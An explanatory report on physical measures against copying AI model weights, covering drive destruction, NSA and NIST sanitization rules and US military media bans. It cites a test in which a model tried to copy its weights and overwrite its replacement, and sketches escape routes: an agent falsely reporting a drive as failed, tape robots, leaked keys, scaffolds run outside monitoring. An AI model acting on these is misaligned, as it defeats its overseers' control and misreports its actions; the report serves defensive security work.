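# Physical measures to stop an AI system copying itself out: destroying storage media, removing drives and restricting write access

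## What it takes for an AI system to copy itself out

A trained AI model is a set of files. A person can copy the model out by writing those files to a drive and taking the drive out of the building. The model can also copy itself out if it can send the files to a machine that its operators do not control. Researchers call this self-exfiltration, and it became a practical worry once companies began to let AI systems run commands on computers for hours at a time.

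Companies try to prevent both kinds of copying largely with software, such as passwords, file permissions, firewalls and monitoring programs. Military and intelligence facilities, which have stored secrets on disks for much longer, also use physical measures. They shred old drives, remove ports from computers, keep secret networks disconnected from all others and record who carries what in and out. Whether these measures would also stop an AI system from copying itself out depends on what has to leave the building and which routes it could take.

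### The weights, and what a copy needs

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and turns the result into the next fragment of text, called a token. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, or parameters, and training adjusts them until the output is good. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that interviewed 32 experts on how to protect weights, treats them as the thing most worth guarding, because they contain the result of the costly computing time, data and improvements in method that went into the model. It cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those models are old now, but weights still cost far more to make than to copy.

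In a working system, the weights are in several places at once. They are stored as files on drives. When an operator starts the model, a server reads the files into its own memory, then passes them to the memory of the accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. A large model is split across many accelerators, each holding a slice of the weights. Ordinary server and accelerator memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but drives keep theirs, so disposal rules deal mostly with drives. Training produces more copies because engineers save snapshots at intervals in case of a crash. RAND distinguishes five settings in which a company may have to protect the same weights: training, research, internal use, public service over the internet, and installation at a customer's site. One of its most urgent recommendations is to bring all copies together on a small number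 of monitored systems.

According to RAND, a thief needs two more things to use a stolen copy. One is the architecture, the plan of how the layers fit together. Many employees know it, and it is small enough for an engineer to memorise. A thief might also work it out from the structure of the weights. The other is enough computing power to run the model, which is far less than it takes to train one. NVIDIA's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* describes a model with 675 billion parameters that the French company Mistral AI trained on 3,000 of NVIDIA's H200 accelerators. According to LLM Stats, a site that collects model specifications, the finished model runs on a single server with several H200s. An escaped copy of a large model therefore cannot run on a laptop, but it does not need a data centre, and one rented or hijacked server of the right kind may be enough.

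### The size of a copy

The storage a model needs is its number of parameters multiplied by the number of bytes for each. The leading closed companies do not publish parameter counts, so an open model has to serve as a substitute. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters in total, of which 52 billion are "active". The active count is smaller because the model consists of many blocks called experts and uses only a few of them for any one token. The choice of experts changes from token to token, so a working copy needs all 1.05 trillion parameters.

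Engineers often store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes. They can also round it to 8 or 4 bits, which shrinks the files but makes the numbers less precise. LLM Stats describes the 8-bit version of the older Mistral model as "no-loss". Rounding to 4 bits usually reduces quality by an amount that depends on the model and the method.

| Precision | Bytes per parameter | Size of the copy | Time to write it at 1,000 MB/s |
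|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2 | 2.1 TB | 35 minutes |
| 8 bits | 1 | 1.05 TB | 17.5 minutes |
| 4 bits | 0.5 | 0.53 TB | about 9 minutes |

(Mistral Large 4 also has a component for images with 1.6 billion parameters. At 16 bits that is about 3 gigabytes, too little to change the table.)

The speed in the last column is the maximum write speed of an 8 TB portable drive, which Best Buy's *SANDISK* listing priced at $889 at the end of June 2026. The drive would hold three 16-bit copies of the model. Micro Center's *Extreme 8TB USB 3.2 (Gen 2 Type-C) Portable SSD* gives dimensions of about 101 by 53 by 10 millimetres, so it fits in a shirt pocket. Manufacturers quote maximum speeds, so the times above are minimums, but drives are getting faster. Sandisk (2026) announced a portable drive with transfers of up to 4,000 MB/s, at which the full 16-bit copy would take under nine minutes. The cheapest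 drive already on sale in the same range, 1 TB for $259.99, has room for the 4-bit copy.

The size of frontier models hinders copying over a network much more than copying onto a drive. RAND expects this size, already terabytes in 2024 and growing, to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. That is right for a network, where an unexplained terabyte of outgoing traffic is conspicuous and a hardware cap on outgoing data can make the transfer take far longer. But models would have to grow about fourfold before a 16-bit copy no longer fit on the $889 drive, and a thief could then use two drives.

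Mistral Large 4 doesn't need these protections because Mistral gives the weights away. RAND points out that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. The measures matter only for weights that a company keeps private.

### The ways out

RAND lists 38 methods an attacker might use to steal weights. Many are ways to get into the system, such as using a stolen password or exploiting a flaw in unpatched software. There are fewer ways to then get the data out.

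- A network link. Any cable or radio connection that leads, through however many intermediate machines, to the outside.
- A carried medium. Someone copies the files to a USB stick, portable drive, optical disc or tape and walks out with it, or takes a drive out of a server.
- A discarded or repaired component. A failed drive goes back to its maker under warranty, or an old server goes to a reseller, with readable data still on it.
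- Permitted outputs. A model that serves customers has to send text out, and text can carry hidden data.
- Emanations, the unintended radio, sound or power signals that equipment gives off.

Permitted outputs are too narrow for a single user to extract a file of this size. A reply of 750 words is roughly 4 kilobytes, so moving the 4-bit copy would take more than 130 million replies, even if every character carried stolen data. A service with hundreds of millions of users does send out that much text, but somebody would have to collect the pieces unnoticed. RAND also lists two attacks that rules about drives don't affect, because they use ordinary answers without moving the weights. In model extraction, an attacker reconstructs parameters from the model's responses, and in distillation, the attacker trains a new model to imitate the old one.

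The simplest way to stop a system copying itself out over a network is an air gap, the absence of any connection between the system and outside networks. A company that sells access to a model over the internet cannot disconnect the servers that answer its customers, so RAND assumes that commercial models need to be available online and recommends completely isolated networks for training and research instead. An isolated system also still needs software updates, new data and replacement parts, and its users want results back. People carry these across the gap, often on removable media, so part of the risk moves from the network to the items they carry. RAND includes "digital access to air-gapped networks" in its list of attacks. The best-known case is Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged centrifuges at an isolated Iranian enrichment plant and that most investigators think came in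 on a USB stick.

RAND's experts largely agreed on how feasible ordinary digital attacks were for different attackers. Their answers varied widely for attacks that use physical access, signals given off by equipment, or recruited insiders. Academics study these attacks less, and fewer attackers use them. The experts did agree that insiders were a serious danger.

### An AI system has no hands

A person can use any of these routes. An AI system on a server can send data along a cable, write to a drive that somebody has left connected, and shape its own outputs, but it needs a person or a machine to remove a drive and carry it away.

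Some data centres have tape libraries, cabinets in which a software-controlled robot arm moves tape cartridges between shelves and drives. An AI system that controlled the software could write its weights to a tape and, in many libraries, have the robot place the tape in the slot from which staff collect cartridges. A person would still have to carry the tape out of the building, perhaps a driver taking it to an off-site backup store without knowing what is on it.

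A person can help an AI system copy itself out without being a conspirator. They may be following a routine, they may believe a false work order, or an AI system may have talked them into it. In each case, the rules on removable media apply when somebody plugs in, unplugs, carries, repairs or throws away a piece of storage. Shredding a discarded drive makes it useless to whoever picks it up, but has no effect on a running model. Media rules therefore act mainly on people, and they restrain an AI system to the extent that it depends on people to move things.

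A missing port or a read-only drive restricts the AI system directly. Without access to writable removable media, the system cannot copy itself onto a tape or drive for someone to carry out unknowingly.

### Theft and self-exfiltration

So far, people have caused the leaks of AI models. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. Evidence of AI systems trying to copy themselves comes mostly from staged tests. In an early test, described by OpenAI and quoted in Willison's *OpenAI o1 System Card*, the company's o1 model found memos describing it as misaligned and due for replacement. In 2% of cases, it then tried to copy out what it took to be its weights and overwrite the new model. The files were stand-ins, so the test is evidence that a 2024 model would sometimes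 make the attempt, but not that it could have succeeded.

Different specialists have tended to work on the theft of AI systems and on AI systems copying themselves out. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) puts self-proliferation in a chapter on agency, alongside deception and persuasion, and covers cybersecurity in a separate chapter. The split has a reason, because a thief and an AI system start from different positions. A thief usually starts outside, or as an employee with limited access, but can physically carry hardware away and may have a government's money. An AI system starts inside the building, but it has no body and must find a server elsewhere that can run it.

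Already running on a company's servers also helps a model less than it might seem, because a model can compute with its weights without being able to read them as a file, just as a person can think without being able to inspect their own neurons. RAND observes that most uses do not require open read access to the full weights, so a company can put them behind an interface that only accepts questions and returns answers. An AI agent also probably works on a different machine from the one that holds the weights. In the discussion under *But have the weights left the server*, a forum post from 2026, one commenter describes the usual arrangement. An inference server holds the weights and produces text, a scaffold server tracks the agent's task and passes along its requests, and an execution server runs the code the agent writes. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox, the restricted environment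 meant to confine that code, has escaped from the execution server but may still have to break into several other systems to reach the weights. This matters for interpreting the 2026 incidents, which Goncalves De Oliviera, in *What do the latest “rogue AI” security incidents mean for businesses?*, places in "capture-the-flag" security tests. However, outsiders are inferring this layout, and another commenter who assumed the same separation called it "only a guess".

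The same discussion includes a case in which no weights move. An agent could copy its scaffold, a small program with some notes, to an outside machine together with stolen login details, and keep sending requests to the company's own servers. The weights stay where they are and the company can cut off the service once it notices, so this is not self-exfiltration. But the agent would be working outside the environment its operators were watching, and searching bags at the exit would not detect it.

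Several measures work against both a human thief and an AI system trying to copy itself out. Keeping fewer copies of the weights leaves fewer for either to reach. Cutting a network link, or capping how much data it can carry, limits what either can send. Removing ports stops an employee from attaching a drive and an AI system from writing to one. Guards, bag searches, background checks and the destruction of old drives work against thieves, but they work against an AI system only if it has a human helper. Monitoring an agent's commands as it works is aimed at the AI system, though it may also catch a person using the agent to steal.

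### Three kinds of measure

Preventing anyone from copying weights through a server's USB port is a simple example of how physical, procedural and software measures differ.

The owner can remove the port or buy a server without one. These are physical measures, which use hardware or its absence as a barrier. The owner can instead use a procedural measure, a rule that people carry out, such as requiring two authorised people to be present whenever anyone connects a drive and to record its serial number. A third option is a software control, a limit that running code enforces, such as setting the operating system to refuse USB storage.

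A software setting, a two-person rule and a removed port fail in different ways. An intruder or AI system that gains administrator rights can reverse the software setting remotely in seconds, but cannot reinstall a port. The two-person rule survives a complete takeover of the server because it does not run on the server, but it depends on two people who may be tired, rushed or colluding. Removing a port takes away a convenient way for technicians to repair the machine, and it leaves the network cable in place. An open port can let an attacker in as well as letting data out. RAND mentions a USB cable, on sale for $180, that gives an attacker full remote control of the device it is plugged into.

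A system that does useful work has to let some data through, so software controls are still needed to decide which. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers to rate areas of AI security work. They rated access control, management of the keys that encrypt weights, and confidential computing, which protects data inside the chip while it is in use, as highly important. But they doubted that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress on any of them. Only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and each rated only a few areas, so the results are a rough indication at best. Still, these doubts help explain the interest in barriers that are simpler to build and check.

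Hardware and software are hard to separate in practice. A drive contains a small computer that runs its own stored program, the firmware, and the "read-only" switch on a memory card may only signal the card reader not to write. An owner who wants a barrier that no program can undo has to find out whether the switch breaks a circuit or only sends a signal that software could override.

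## Grinding and shredding storage media

Once a drive is destroyed, no one has to trust its switches or firmware. Facilities that handle classified material therefore destroy most storage devices after use, so that disks and memory sticks do not leave in a readable state. Destroying drives to protect AI weights borrows from this practice, which was meant to stop a person walking out with secrets. Its success depends on the type of disk, the size of the pieces and whether anyone counted the drives.

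### How thoroughly to erase

Deleting a file usually removes its entry from an index and leaves the data where it was. Sanitization means making the data itself unrecoverable. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes the best-known guide to it, numbered SP 800-88, and issued Revision 2 in September 2025. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) defines sanitization as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort". The guide has three grades:

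- Clear means overwriting the data, or resetting the device with its ordinary commands, everywhere that a user can address. This stops someone who plugs the device in and runs recovery software.
- Purge means erasing the data so thoroughly that a well-equipped laboratory could not recover it. The device may still work afterwards.
- Destroy means defeating the same laboratory and also leaving the device unusable.

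The difference between clear and purge matters most for flash, the memory in USB sticks and solid-state drives. Flash cells wear out with use, so the drive spreads writes across them and keeps spare blocks that the user cannot reach. When a program overwrites a file, the drive often writes the new data elsewhere and leaves the old data in place for a while. A cleared drive can therefore still hold parts of a model in its spare blocks.

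The 2014 edition of SP 800-88 gave practical advice on techniques. For nearly all of them, NIST now refers readers to the engineering standard IEEE 2883, to National Security Agency (NSA) specifications, or to another standard their organisation has approved. A company that says it follows SP 800-88 therefore still has to choose which technical rules to apply. One that expects foreign intelligence services to search its discarded media would probably choose the NSA's.

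The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, sets a stricter test than NIST. NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026) defines sanitization as preventing recovery by "any known technique or analysis", and says the process leaves the device inoperable. The manual has no equivalent of NIST's "clear" method, and its methods depend on the device type rather than how secret its contents were.

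| Medium | Methods the NSA accepts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary hard disk | Degauss, then deform the platters; or cut to 2 mm; or burn above 670 °C |
| Hard disk with built-in flash (hybrid) | Cut the whole drive to 2 mm; or treat the disk and the circuit board separately; or burn above 670 °C |
| Heat-assisted hard disk (HAMR) | Burn above 670 °C |
| Magnetic tape | Degauss; or cut to about 2 mm; or burn above 650 °C |
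| Flash: solid-state drives, USB sticks, memory cards | Cut to 2 mm; or burn above 500 °C |
| CD | Cut up, emboss or grind; or burn above 600 °C |
| DVD and Blu-ray | Cut up; or burn above 600 °C |
| Ordinary working memory (DRAM) | Remove all power for at least an hour |

The 2 mm figure is the longest edge any piece may have. The manual gives no size for discs and defers to the NSA's lists of evaluated equipment, which name the models that have passed the agency's tests. The manual also allows any other methods specified in those lists.

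The last row of the table matters for AI because the fast memory attached to accelerators is a form of DRAM. An accelerator that held part of a model's weights no longer holds them an hour after losing all power, including battery power. But some newer kinds of memory keep their contents without power, as do the small flash chips often found on circuit boards. NSA advises anyone who cannot identify the memory in a device to ask the manufacturer for a "statement of volatility", which lists the parts that lose their contents without power.

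### What the machines do

A disc grinder is the simplest of these machines and the least relevant to model weights. A CD holds its data in a thin reflective layer just under the label, on top of more than a millimetre of clear plastic. The grinder abrades the label side until that layer is dust, leaving a blank plastic disc. NSA accepts grinding only for CDs, probably because the other discs are built differently. A DVD's recorded layer is midway through the disc, and a Blu-ray's is close to the face opposite the label, so grinding the label side of either may not reach the data. The three look alike, and staff who cannot tell which type they have must treat the disc as a Blu-ray.

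A CD holds about 700 megabytes, so the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would fill 3,000 CDs at 16 bits per parameter, or 750 at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy would fit on five of the largest Blu-ray discs, which hold 128 gigabytes each, and the grinder does not work on Blu-ray discs.

Degaussers work on magnetic media. A hard disk stores data on spinning platters as tiny regions magnetised in one direction or another. A degausser erases the data by exposing the whole drive to a magnetic field strong enough to realign all these regions. This also erases the guide tracks that the drive uses to position its reading head, so a modern drive no longer works afterwards.

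A degausser's magnetic field has to overcome the material's resistance to being remagnetised, called its coercivity. Recycling Today describes a degausser from Security Engineered Machinery (SEM), a US manufacturer, that produces 20,000 gauss. SEM rates it for hard disks with a coercivity of up to 5,000 oersteds. Gauss and oersteds are numerically equal in air, so the field is four times that maximum. Degaussers with permanent magnets weaken after a hard knock or above about 49 °C, and those that fire an electric pulse weaken with repeated use, so the NSA requires a test before every session.

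A degaussed disk looks the same as an untreated one. The NSA requires the operator to damage the platters as well as degauss the disk, either with a machine called a deformer or by any other means. In its April 2026 equipment list, the agency requires a deformer to bend, punch or crimp every platter within 30 seconds, and warns that deforming alone does not sanitize a disk (NSA, 2026). The University of Tennessee's *Appendix 3 Sanitization Methods* explains that bending or cutting can leave undamaged portions that advanced techniques could still read.

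Degaussing does not erase flash memory, which stores data as electric charge trapped in insulated cells. A magnetic field does not release that charge. Staff can degauss flash without realizing it, because some solid-state drives look identical to hard disks, and some hard disks, called hybrids, also contain flash. The NSA treats any laptop hard disk made after 2005 and any enterprise hard disk made after 2012 as a possible hybrid. An operator who degausses a hybrid and bends its platters may leave the flash on its circuit board intact.

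A disintegrator is the machine to use for flash. An ordinary shredder cuts a drive once, into strips or chunks. SEM's *Hard Drives vs. SSDs* explains that a disintegrator has a rotor with knives above a screen with holes of a set size. The knives keep cutting the pieces until they are small enough to fall through the holes. NSA (2021) tests machines for its solid-state list by feeding them a random assortment of the devices that the manufacturer claims they can destroy.

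### The new hard disks

Facilities can still buy approved machines for flash, but their options for hard disks have narrowed. NSA's list of approved hard-disk disintegrators had one entry in October 2025, GigaBiter's GB21 (NSA, 2025), and none by April 2026. A facility that did not already own a disintegrator could still degauss and deform ordinary disks, or burn them. An organisation that already owned a GB21 could probably keep using it, because NSA allows Defense Department users to use a machine for six years after removing it from a list. Intelligence agencies follow their own policies.

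Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) is a bigger obstacle. A HAMR drive uses a material with such high coercivity that its writing head cannot change the magnetisation at room temperature. A laser briefly heats a tiny spot so that the head can write to it, and the magnetisation locks as the spot cools. The material lets manufacturers store more data on a disk, but it also resists degaussers designed for older materials. Incineration works because enough heat destroys the magnetic order across the whole disk at once. It is the only method the NSA names for these drives in the manual and the April list.

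Manufacturers sell HAMR drives mainly to data centres for bulk storage, so an AI company could easily have its training data and old snapshots on them. NSA warns that any hard disk made after 2020 may be a HAMR drive. Staff who know to look can recognise one by the laser notice on its label. Few office buildings or data centres have a furnace that reaches 670 °C. To use the approved destruction method, an owner without one has to send the drive out of the building intact, which the destruction rule was meant to prevent. A guarded lorry and an escort reduce the risk. Another solution is to keep weights off HAMR drives.

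### How much a fragment can hold

Flash memory is so dense that a 2 mm fragment can hold gigabytes of data. At 20 gigabits per square millimetre, a fragment 2 mm on each side (4 square millimetres) holds 80 gigabits, or 10 gigabytes. In 2025 Samsung presented a denser chip, with 28 gigabits per square millimetre. A fragment of that chip the same size would hold 14 gigabytes.

4 mm² × 28 gigabits per mm² = 112 gigabits = 14 gigabytes

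That is enough to hold a small model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits. About 38 such fragments could hold the 4-bit copy of the trillion-parameter model. A fragment could hold even more if it came from a stacked package, in which manufacturers put up to 16 thin chips in little more than a millimetre of height. If the knives cut cleanly through a stack and left its layers together, one fragment could contain 224 gigabytes, but they are more likely to crack and separate the layers.

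Data is hard to recover from a fragment of a flash chip. A working chip reads its cells through long, fine wires that lead to circuits elsewhere on the chip. Cutting the chip severs these wires, so a fragment can't be plugged in and read. A laboratory would have to measure the charge in each cell directly. Researchers have done this with electron microscopes on older flash, but those chips had a single layer of much larger cells, while current ones have hundreds of layers.

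A laboratory that managed this would still have to reassemble the files. The drive's controller scrambles data before writing it, adds error-correcting codes and spreads each file over many chips. The map of where the pieces belong is on some other fragment. The laboratory would have to find that fragment among the remains of other drives, because NSA tells operators to destroy devices in bulk where feasible and mix the debris. If the drive was encrypted, the recovered bits are meaningless without the key.

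The weights of a large model are also a poor target for this sort of recovery. A few kilobytes from a spy agency's drive might contain a list of names that could get people killed. A 14-gigabyte fragment can hold less than 3% of the trillion-parameter model, even at 4 bits per parameter, and that part is of little use without the rest. The 2 mm rule is therefore probably stricter than necessary for the weights of a large model, but it makes more sense for AI companies' smaller secrets, such as passwords, encryption keys and the code for training methods.

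Coarse shredding is much riskier. At Samsung's density, a chip that holds a terabit, or 128 gigabytes, is about 6 mm on a side. A shredder that produces pieces 20 or 30 mm wide can let whole chips through, and a technician who finds one can solder it to a reader. A microSD card, at 15 by 11 mm, could come out intact, with all its data.

### Erasing the key instead of the data

Like a disintegrator, cryptographic erase makes a drive's data unreadable, but it does so in software. A drive that supports it encrypts everything it stores with a key, a secret number that the drive generates itself. The drive decrypts the data as legitimate users read it, so they never notice the encryption. To sanitize the drive, the owner orders it to destroy the key. The encrypted data stays on the drive, but reading it now requires guessing the key, which typically has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. The operation takes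 seconds, even on a drive that would take hours to overwrite, and the owner can use the drive again.

The method works only if all data was encrypted from the first write, since unencrypted remnants may otherwise survive in spare blocks. The owner must also destroy every copy of the key, including backups and any copy held on a central server. The manufacturer must have built the encryption properly, which an owner can hardly check. In 2018, researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands reported that they could get past the encryption on several popular solid-state drives without the password. One Samsung model could leave an old copy of the key in a spare block when it moved data around.

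In Revision 2, NIST kept detailed guidance on cryptographic erase but deferred to outside standards for most other techniques. The new text covers more types of key, how to wipe keys, when an owner may rely on keys managed outside the drive, and how far to trust a vendor's implementation of the erase commands. The NSA's manual does not list cryptographic erase as a method for any medium. According to Cigent's *Verified Data Sanitization*, destruction rules like the NSA's arose because studies found that drives' built-in erase commands gave inconsistent results. Cigent has no obvious reason to exaggerate the case for these rules, since it sells an alternative to destruction and argues that they are out of date.

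It makes sense to erase a drive's encryption key and then put the drive through a disintegrator, because the two methods fail for different reasons. Any chip the knives miss holds only encrypted data with no key, and the disintegrator breaks up the chips even if somebody kept the key or the manufacturer implemented the encryption badly. Erasing the key first also protects the drive until it reaches the disintegrator.

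Combining key erasure with shredding also guards against an AI system leaking the key. A model that can send out only text has too little bandwidth to send its weights, but it could fit a 256-bit key, which is 64 characters in hexadecimal, into a single reply. If the model gained access to the server that manages the keys, and an accomplice bought the company's old drives, the accomplice might be able to read a drive that the company believed it had erased. If the drive has been shredded into 2 mm pieces, the leaked key is of very little use.

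Neither method protects a drive in use. A running server has to read the weights, so either it has the key or the drive decrypts the data for it. An intruder or AI system with sufficient rights on that server can read them as ordinary files.

### A rule that media never leave

A facility can adopt a rule that storage media brought inside may leave only as debris. To enforce it, the facility must account for every device from arrival to destruction.

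Staff bring all storage in through one entrance and record each device's serial number, type and owner in a register before anyone uses it. While the device is in service, the register shows which machine or safe it is in. When it fails or becomes obsolete, one person takes it to the disintegrator and another checks its serial number against the register, watches it go in and signs. Later, a third person checks that the number of devices brought in equals the number still in the facility plus the number destroyed.

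The rule makes carrying data expensive. In a media policy, NSA (2019) limited each magnetic or solid-state device to a single data transfer, partly because the sanitization methods destroy the device. At the prices in the previous section, a facility that moved one large file a day, each on a new 1 TB drive, would spend about $95,000 a year on drives. That is small beside the cost of training a frontier model, but it is an incentive to move data less often. The NSA policy also required users to scan removable media for malicious software at every use, because media can carry it into a facility.

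NSA also requires the owner of a destroyed device to review the risk and formally downgrade the debris to unclassified before it is recycled or thrown away. The manual calls this step administrative declassification. The review gives someone a chance to notice that the pieces are too big or that a CD grinder was used on DVDs.

Reconciliation detects missing devices only if somebody logged them. Suppose a facility has registered 1,000 drives, of which 940 are in its racks and 60 have gone through the disintegrator. If a server arrived with an extra start-up drive that nobody noticed, an engineer could copy the weights to it and take it home, and the figures would still balance. Reconciliation would also miss a microSD card hidden in a phone case. To guard against these devices, the facility needs searches at the door, an inspection of every new machine for hidden storage, and computers without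 usable ports.

Someone could also fool a witness by putting a label with the right serial number on the wrong drive, or by removing the flash chips and destroying the empty case. Reading the serial number electronically before destruction reveals a swapped label if the drive still works. Opening the case reveals missing chips, but this takes time and an operator who knows what should be inside.

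### Failed drives and careless disposal

The rule is hardest to follow when a drive fails, because under an ordinary warranty the customer sends the failed drive back to the manufacturer for a replacement. A fault in the electronics can disable a drive but leave the data intact on its platters or chips. A dead drive does not respond to commands, so the owner cannot overwrite the data or erase an encryption key stored inside the drive. A repairer who replaces the faulty part may be able to read everything.

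Several server manufacturers sell a warranty option that lets the customer keep failed drives. The customer pays more, and the manufacturer can't examine the drive to find out why it failed. The extra cost is small for a company guarding model weights. If 1 in 100 drives failed each year at a site with 100,000 of them, staff would have about 1,000 to destroy, or three a day. Storing the encryption key outside the drive also helps, because the owner can destroy the key even if the drive no longer works.

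An AI system could in principle exploit the warranty process. Technicians use monitoring software to decide which drives to replace, and companies increasingly let AI agents run such software. An agent with enough access could write the weights to a healthy drive and then report the drive as failed. A technician would remove it and a courier would take it away, neither knowing that it held the weights. The scenario is far-fetched because the agent would still need someone at the other end who knew what to look for and had the hardware to run the model, but destroying drives on site prevents it anyway.

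Carelessness has caused better-documented losses. In 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Morgan Stanley's wealth management business $35 million over its handling of old equipment that held the personal data of about 15 million customers. The firm had hired a moving company to retire thousands of hard drives and servers, although the movers had no experience of destroying data. The movers sold many of the devices to another company, and some ended up on an internet auction site with customers' data still on them. The firm never got most of the devices back. It settled without admitting or denying the findings.

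The same case included a second failure, when the firm replaced servers in its local offices. A reconciliation of records showed that 42 servers were missing, but it came too late to recover them. The devices had come with encryption, which would have made the loss matter far less, but the firm had left it switched off for years.

It is hard to tell how common such failures are. Blancco, which sells software for erasing drives, reports in a 2026 survey that over 30% of enterprises had a data leak in the previous year, and attributes a third of those leaks to drives or devices that the owner redeployed with data still on them. These figures imply that about one enterprise in ten had this problem within a year. The true rate may be lower, because concern about leftover data helps Blancco sell its software.

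Destroying the drives in an on-site disintegrator, with a witness present, would have prevented the sales in the Morgan Stanley case. It does much less to stop an AI system that can reach a network, because the system can copy itself out without any drive leaving the building. Over an ordinary data-centre link of 10 gigabits per second, all 2.1 terabytes of the example model could be sent out in 28 minutes, and the 4-bit copy in seven. Checking the register of drives would not reveal the transfer, because no drive would be missing.

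## Removing drives, ports and write access: the US military's isolated networks

An AI system can't copy itself out over a network if every link to the outside is cut. The US military keeps its secret networks apart from the internet, so files mostly have to leave on something a person carries, such as a memory stick, a disc or paper. Since 2008 it has banned removable media, disabled the functions that write to them and removed some of the hardware. People still got large numbers of secrets out in 2010, 2013 and 2022–23, each time by a route that the rules had left open.

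SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, is the best documented of these networks. It works like a private internet for material classified up to Secret. In *Joint Statement for the Record*, Takai and Ferguson (2011) told the US Senate on behalf of the Defense Department that SIPRNet connected about 2,000 sites and had 400,000 to 500,000 military users.

### The memory-stick ban of 2008

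Lynn (2010), then deputy defence secretary, wrote in *Defending a New Domain* that someone had plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and that a program on the drive had then spread unnoticed through classified and unclassified networks. Lynn later explained that the person had been using the drive to move data from an unclassified network to a classified one.

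*Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011) reports that NSA analysts found the program because it kept trying to signal to its maker. It also looked for documents to steal and copied itself onto other memory sticks. The network had no direct link to the internet, but the sticks could carry data in and out. Analysts at the security company Kaspersky later described how the program, known as Agent.btz, saved information about each infected machine to a file on any stick plugged into it. An attacker could then get that information if somebody used the stick on an online computer.

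Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency. Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, reported that some of the troops who cleaned up the infection doubted this, because the program was a variant of a fairly harmless three-year-old worm. If they were right, people carried a crude program across an air gap in the course of their work, without anyone directing it there, which makes the case more worrying for anyone who wants to contain an AI system.

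US Strategic Command banned thumb drives in November 2008. *Cyber Attack Spurs Thumb Drive Ban* (2008) also lists recordable CDs, DVDs and floppy disks among the banned media, while Garamone (2010), in *Military officials ease thumb drive, flash media bans*, mentions only thumb drives and other flash media. In practice, troops in Iraq and Afghanistan kept using CDs.

The ban caused a backlash from officers who relied on the sticks to download combat imagery and share reports, according to a *Washington Post* passage quoted in emptywheel's *Operation Buckshot Yankee and WikiLeaks* (2011). Valentine (2009), in *Using unauthorized portable media now carries penalties*, reported that people in the Air Force District of Washington kept plugging devices in despite a daily on-screen reminder of the ban. The district began disabling any computer that someone had plugged a device into. This deterred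 careless users, but a person who needed only one successful copy might not have minded losing the computer afterwards.

On 12 February 2010, Strategic Command allowed flash media again for essential missions. According to Garamone, users could use only devices that the government had bought and inventoried, they could not plug them into outside computers without permission, and auditors would check users and drives at random. Units in Afghanistan and Iraq had priority for kits that scanned and filtered the files. The order covered the unclassified, secret and top-secret networks, according to Inside Defense, but Air Mobility Command reported that the Air Force was keeping its own ban for now. In June, U.S. Strategic Command's *Federal Times clarification* (2010) corrected a columnist who had written that the ban was over.

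### Manning's discs and the order to disable writing

Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq then known as Bradley, was already copying files when the military allowed USB sticks again. In early 2010 she took hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables from SIPRNet and gave them to WikiLeaks. In online chats that *Wired* published that year, she described bringing in a rewritable CD labelled as music, erasing the music and writing the files to the disc. The roughly 250,000 cables came to about 1.6 gigabytes of text, according to *The Guardian*, and could have fitted on one CD when compressed. The 4-bit copy of the trillion-parameter model is more than 300 times as large as the uncompressed cables.

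The disc drive was open because commanders in the war zones wanted troops to be able to move information quickly between networks, including those of allies. Thomas Ferguson, a senior Defense Department intelligence official, explained this at a March 2011 hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, the transcript of which was published as *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks* (2012). Many agencies in the United States had closed their ports a decade or more earlier, but the military accepted the risk of open drives in the war zones. Monitoring software was running on about 40% of systems in the United States at the time, but it was not available in the war zones, where units had assembled their networks from mismatched parts.

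After WikiLeaks began publishing the cables, US Cyber Command ordered the military to disable writing to removable media on every SIPRNet machine by default. eWEEK reported that an Air Force order dated 3 December 2010 required its staff to stop using removable media on SIPRNet immediately. According to CBS News, the Air Force admitted that this could delay missions and threatened to court-martial anyone who disobeyed.

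In March 2011, Takai and Ferguson reported that the department had disabled writing to discs and drives on about 88% of SIPRNet machines and left it enabled on the other 12% for operational reasons. They did not say how many machines there were, but if there was one for every four users, at least 12,000 could still do so. Staff were supposed to use these machines under strict controls, for example at designated kiosks with two people present. Ferguson told the senators that kiosks allowed troops to work as fast as before without letting everyone copy data.

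On most of the 88% of computers, a program blocked writing and reported every write attempt to the people monitoring the network. The program was part of the Host Based Security System, which the department was installing on all its workstations. Where it was not yet fully installed, technicians deleted the disc-burning software, changed the computer's settings or took out the drive, the only physical measure among these.

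Contractors connected to the military's networks had to follow the order too. The Defense Security Service's *Checklist for NISP contractors connecting to DoD networks* requires a logbook entry for each document transferred, with the time, the subject, the size, the computer's serial number, and the names of the person copying it and the person receiving it. According to eWEEK, the department introduced the write restrictions as a temporary fix, but a checklist published by STIG Viewer (2026) still requires inspectors to confirm that write access is off by default and that a responsible official has approved everyone who has it.

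### Snowden's permissions and Teixeira's printer

The NSA also restricted memory sticks but made exceptions for people whose jobs required them. Edward Snowden worked as a system administrator for the agency through a contractor, and administrators routinely move files and software between machines. In 2013 he gave journalists a huge collection of NSA documents. Officials told reporters that he used a thumb drive. In his memoir, Snowden wrote that he copied the files onto tiny SD cards and carried them past the guards in a Rubik's cube, in his sock or in his cheek.

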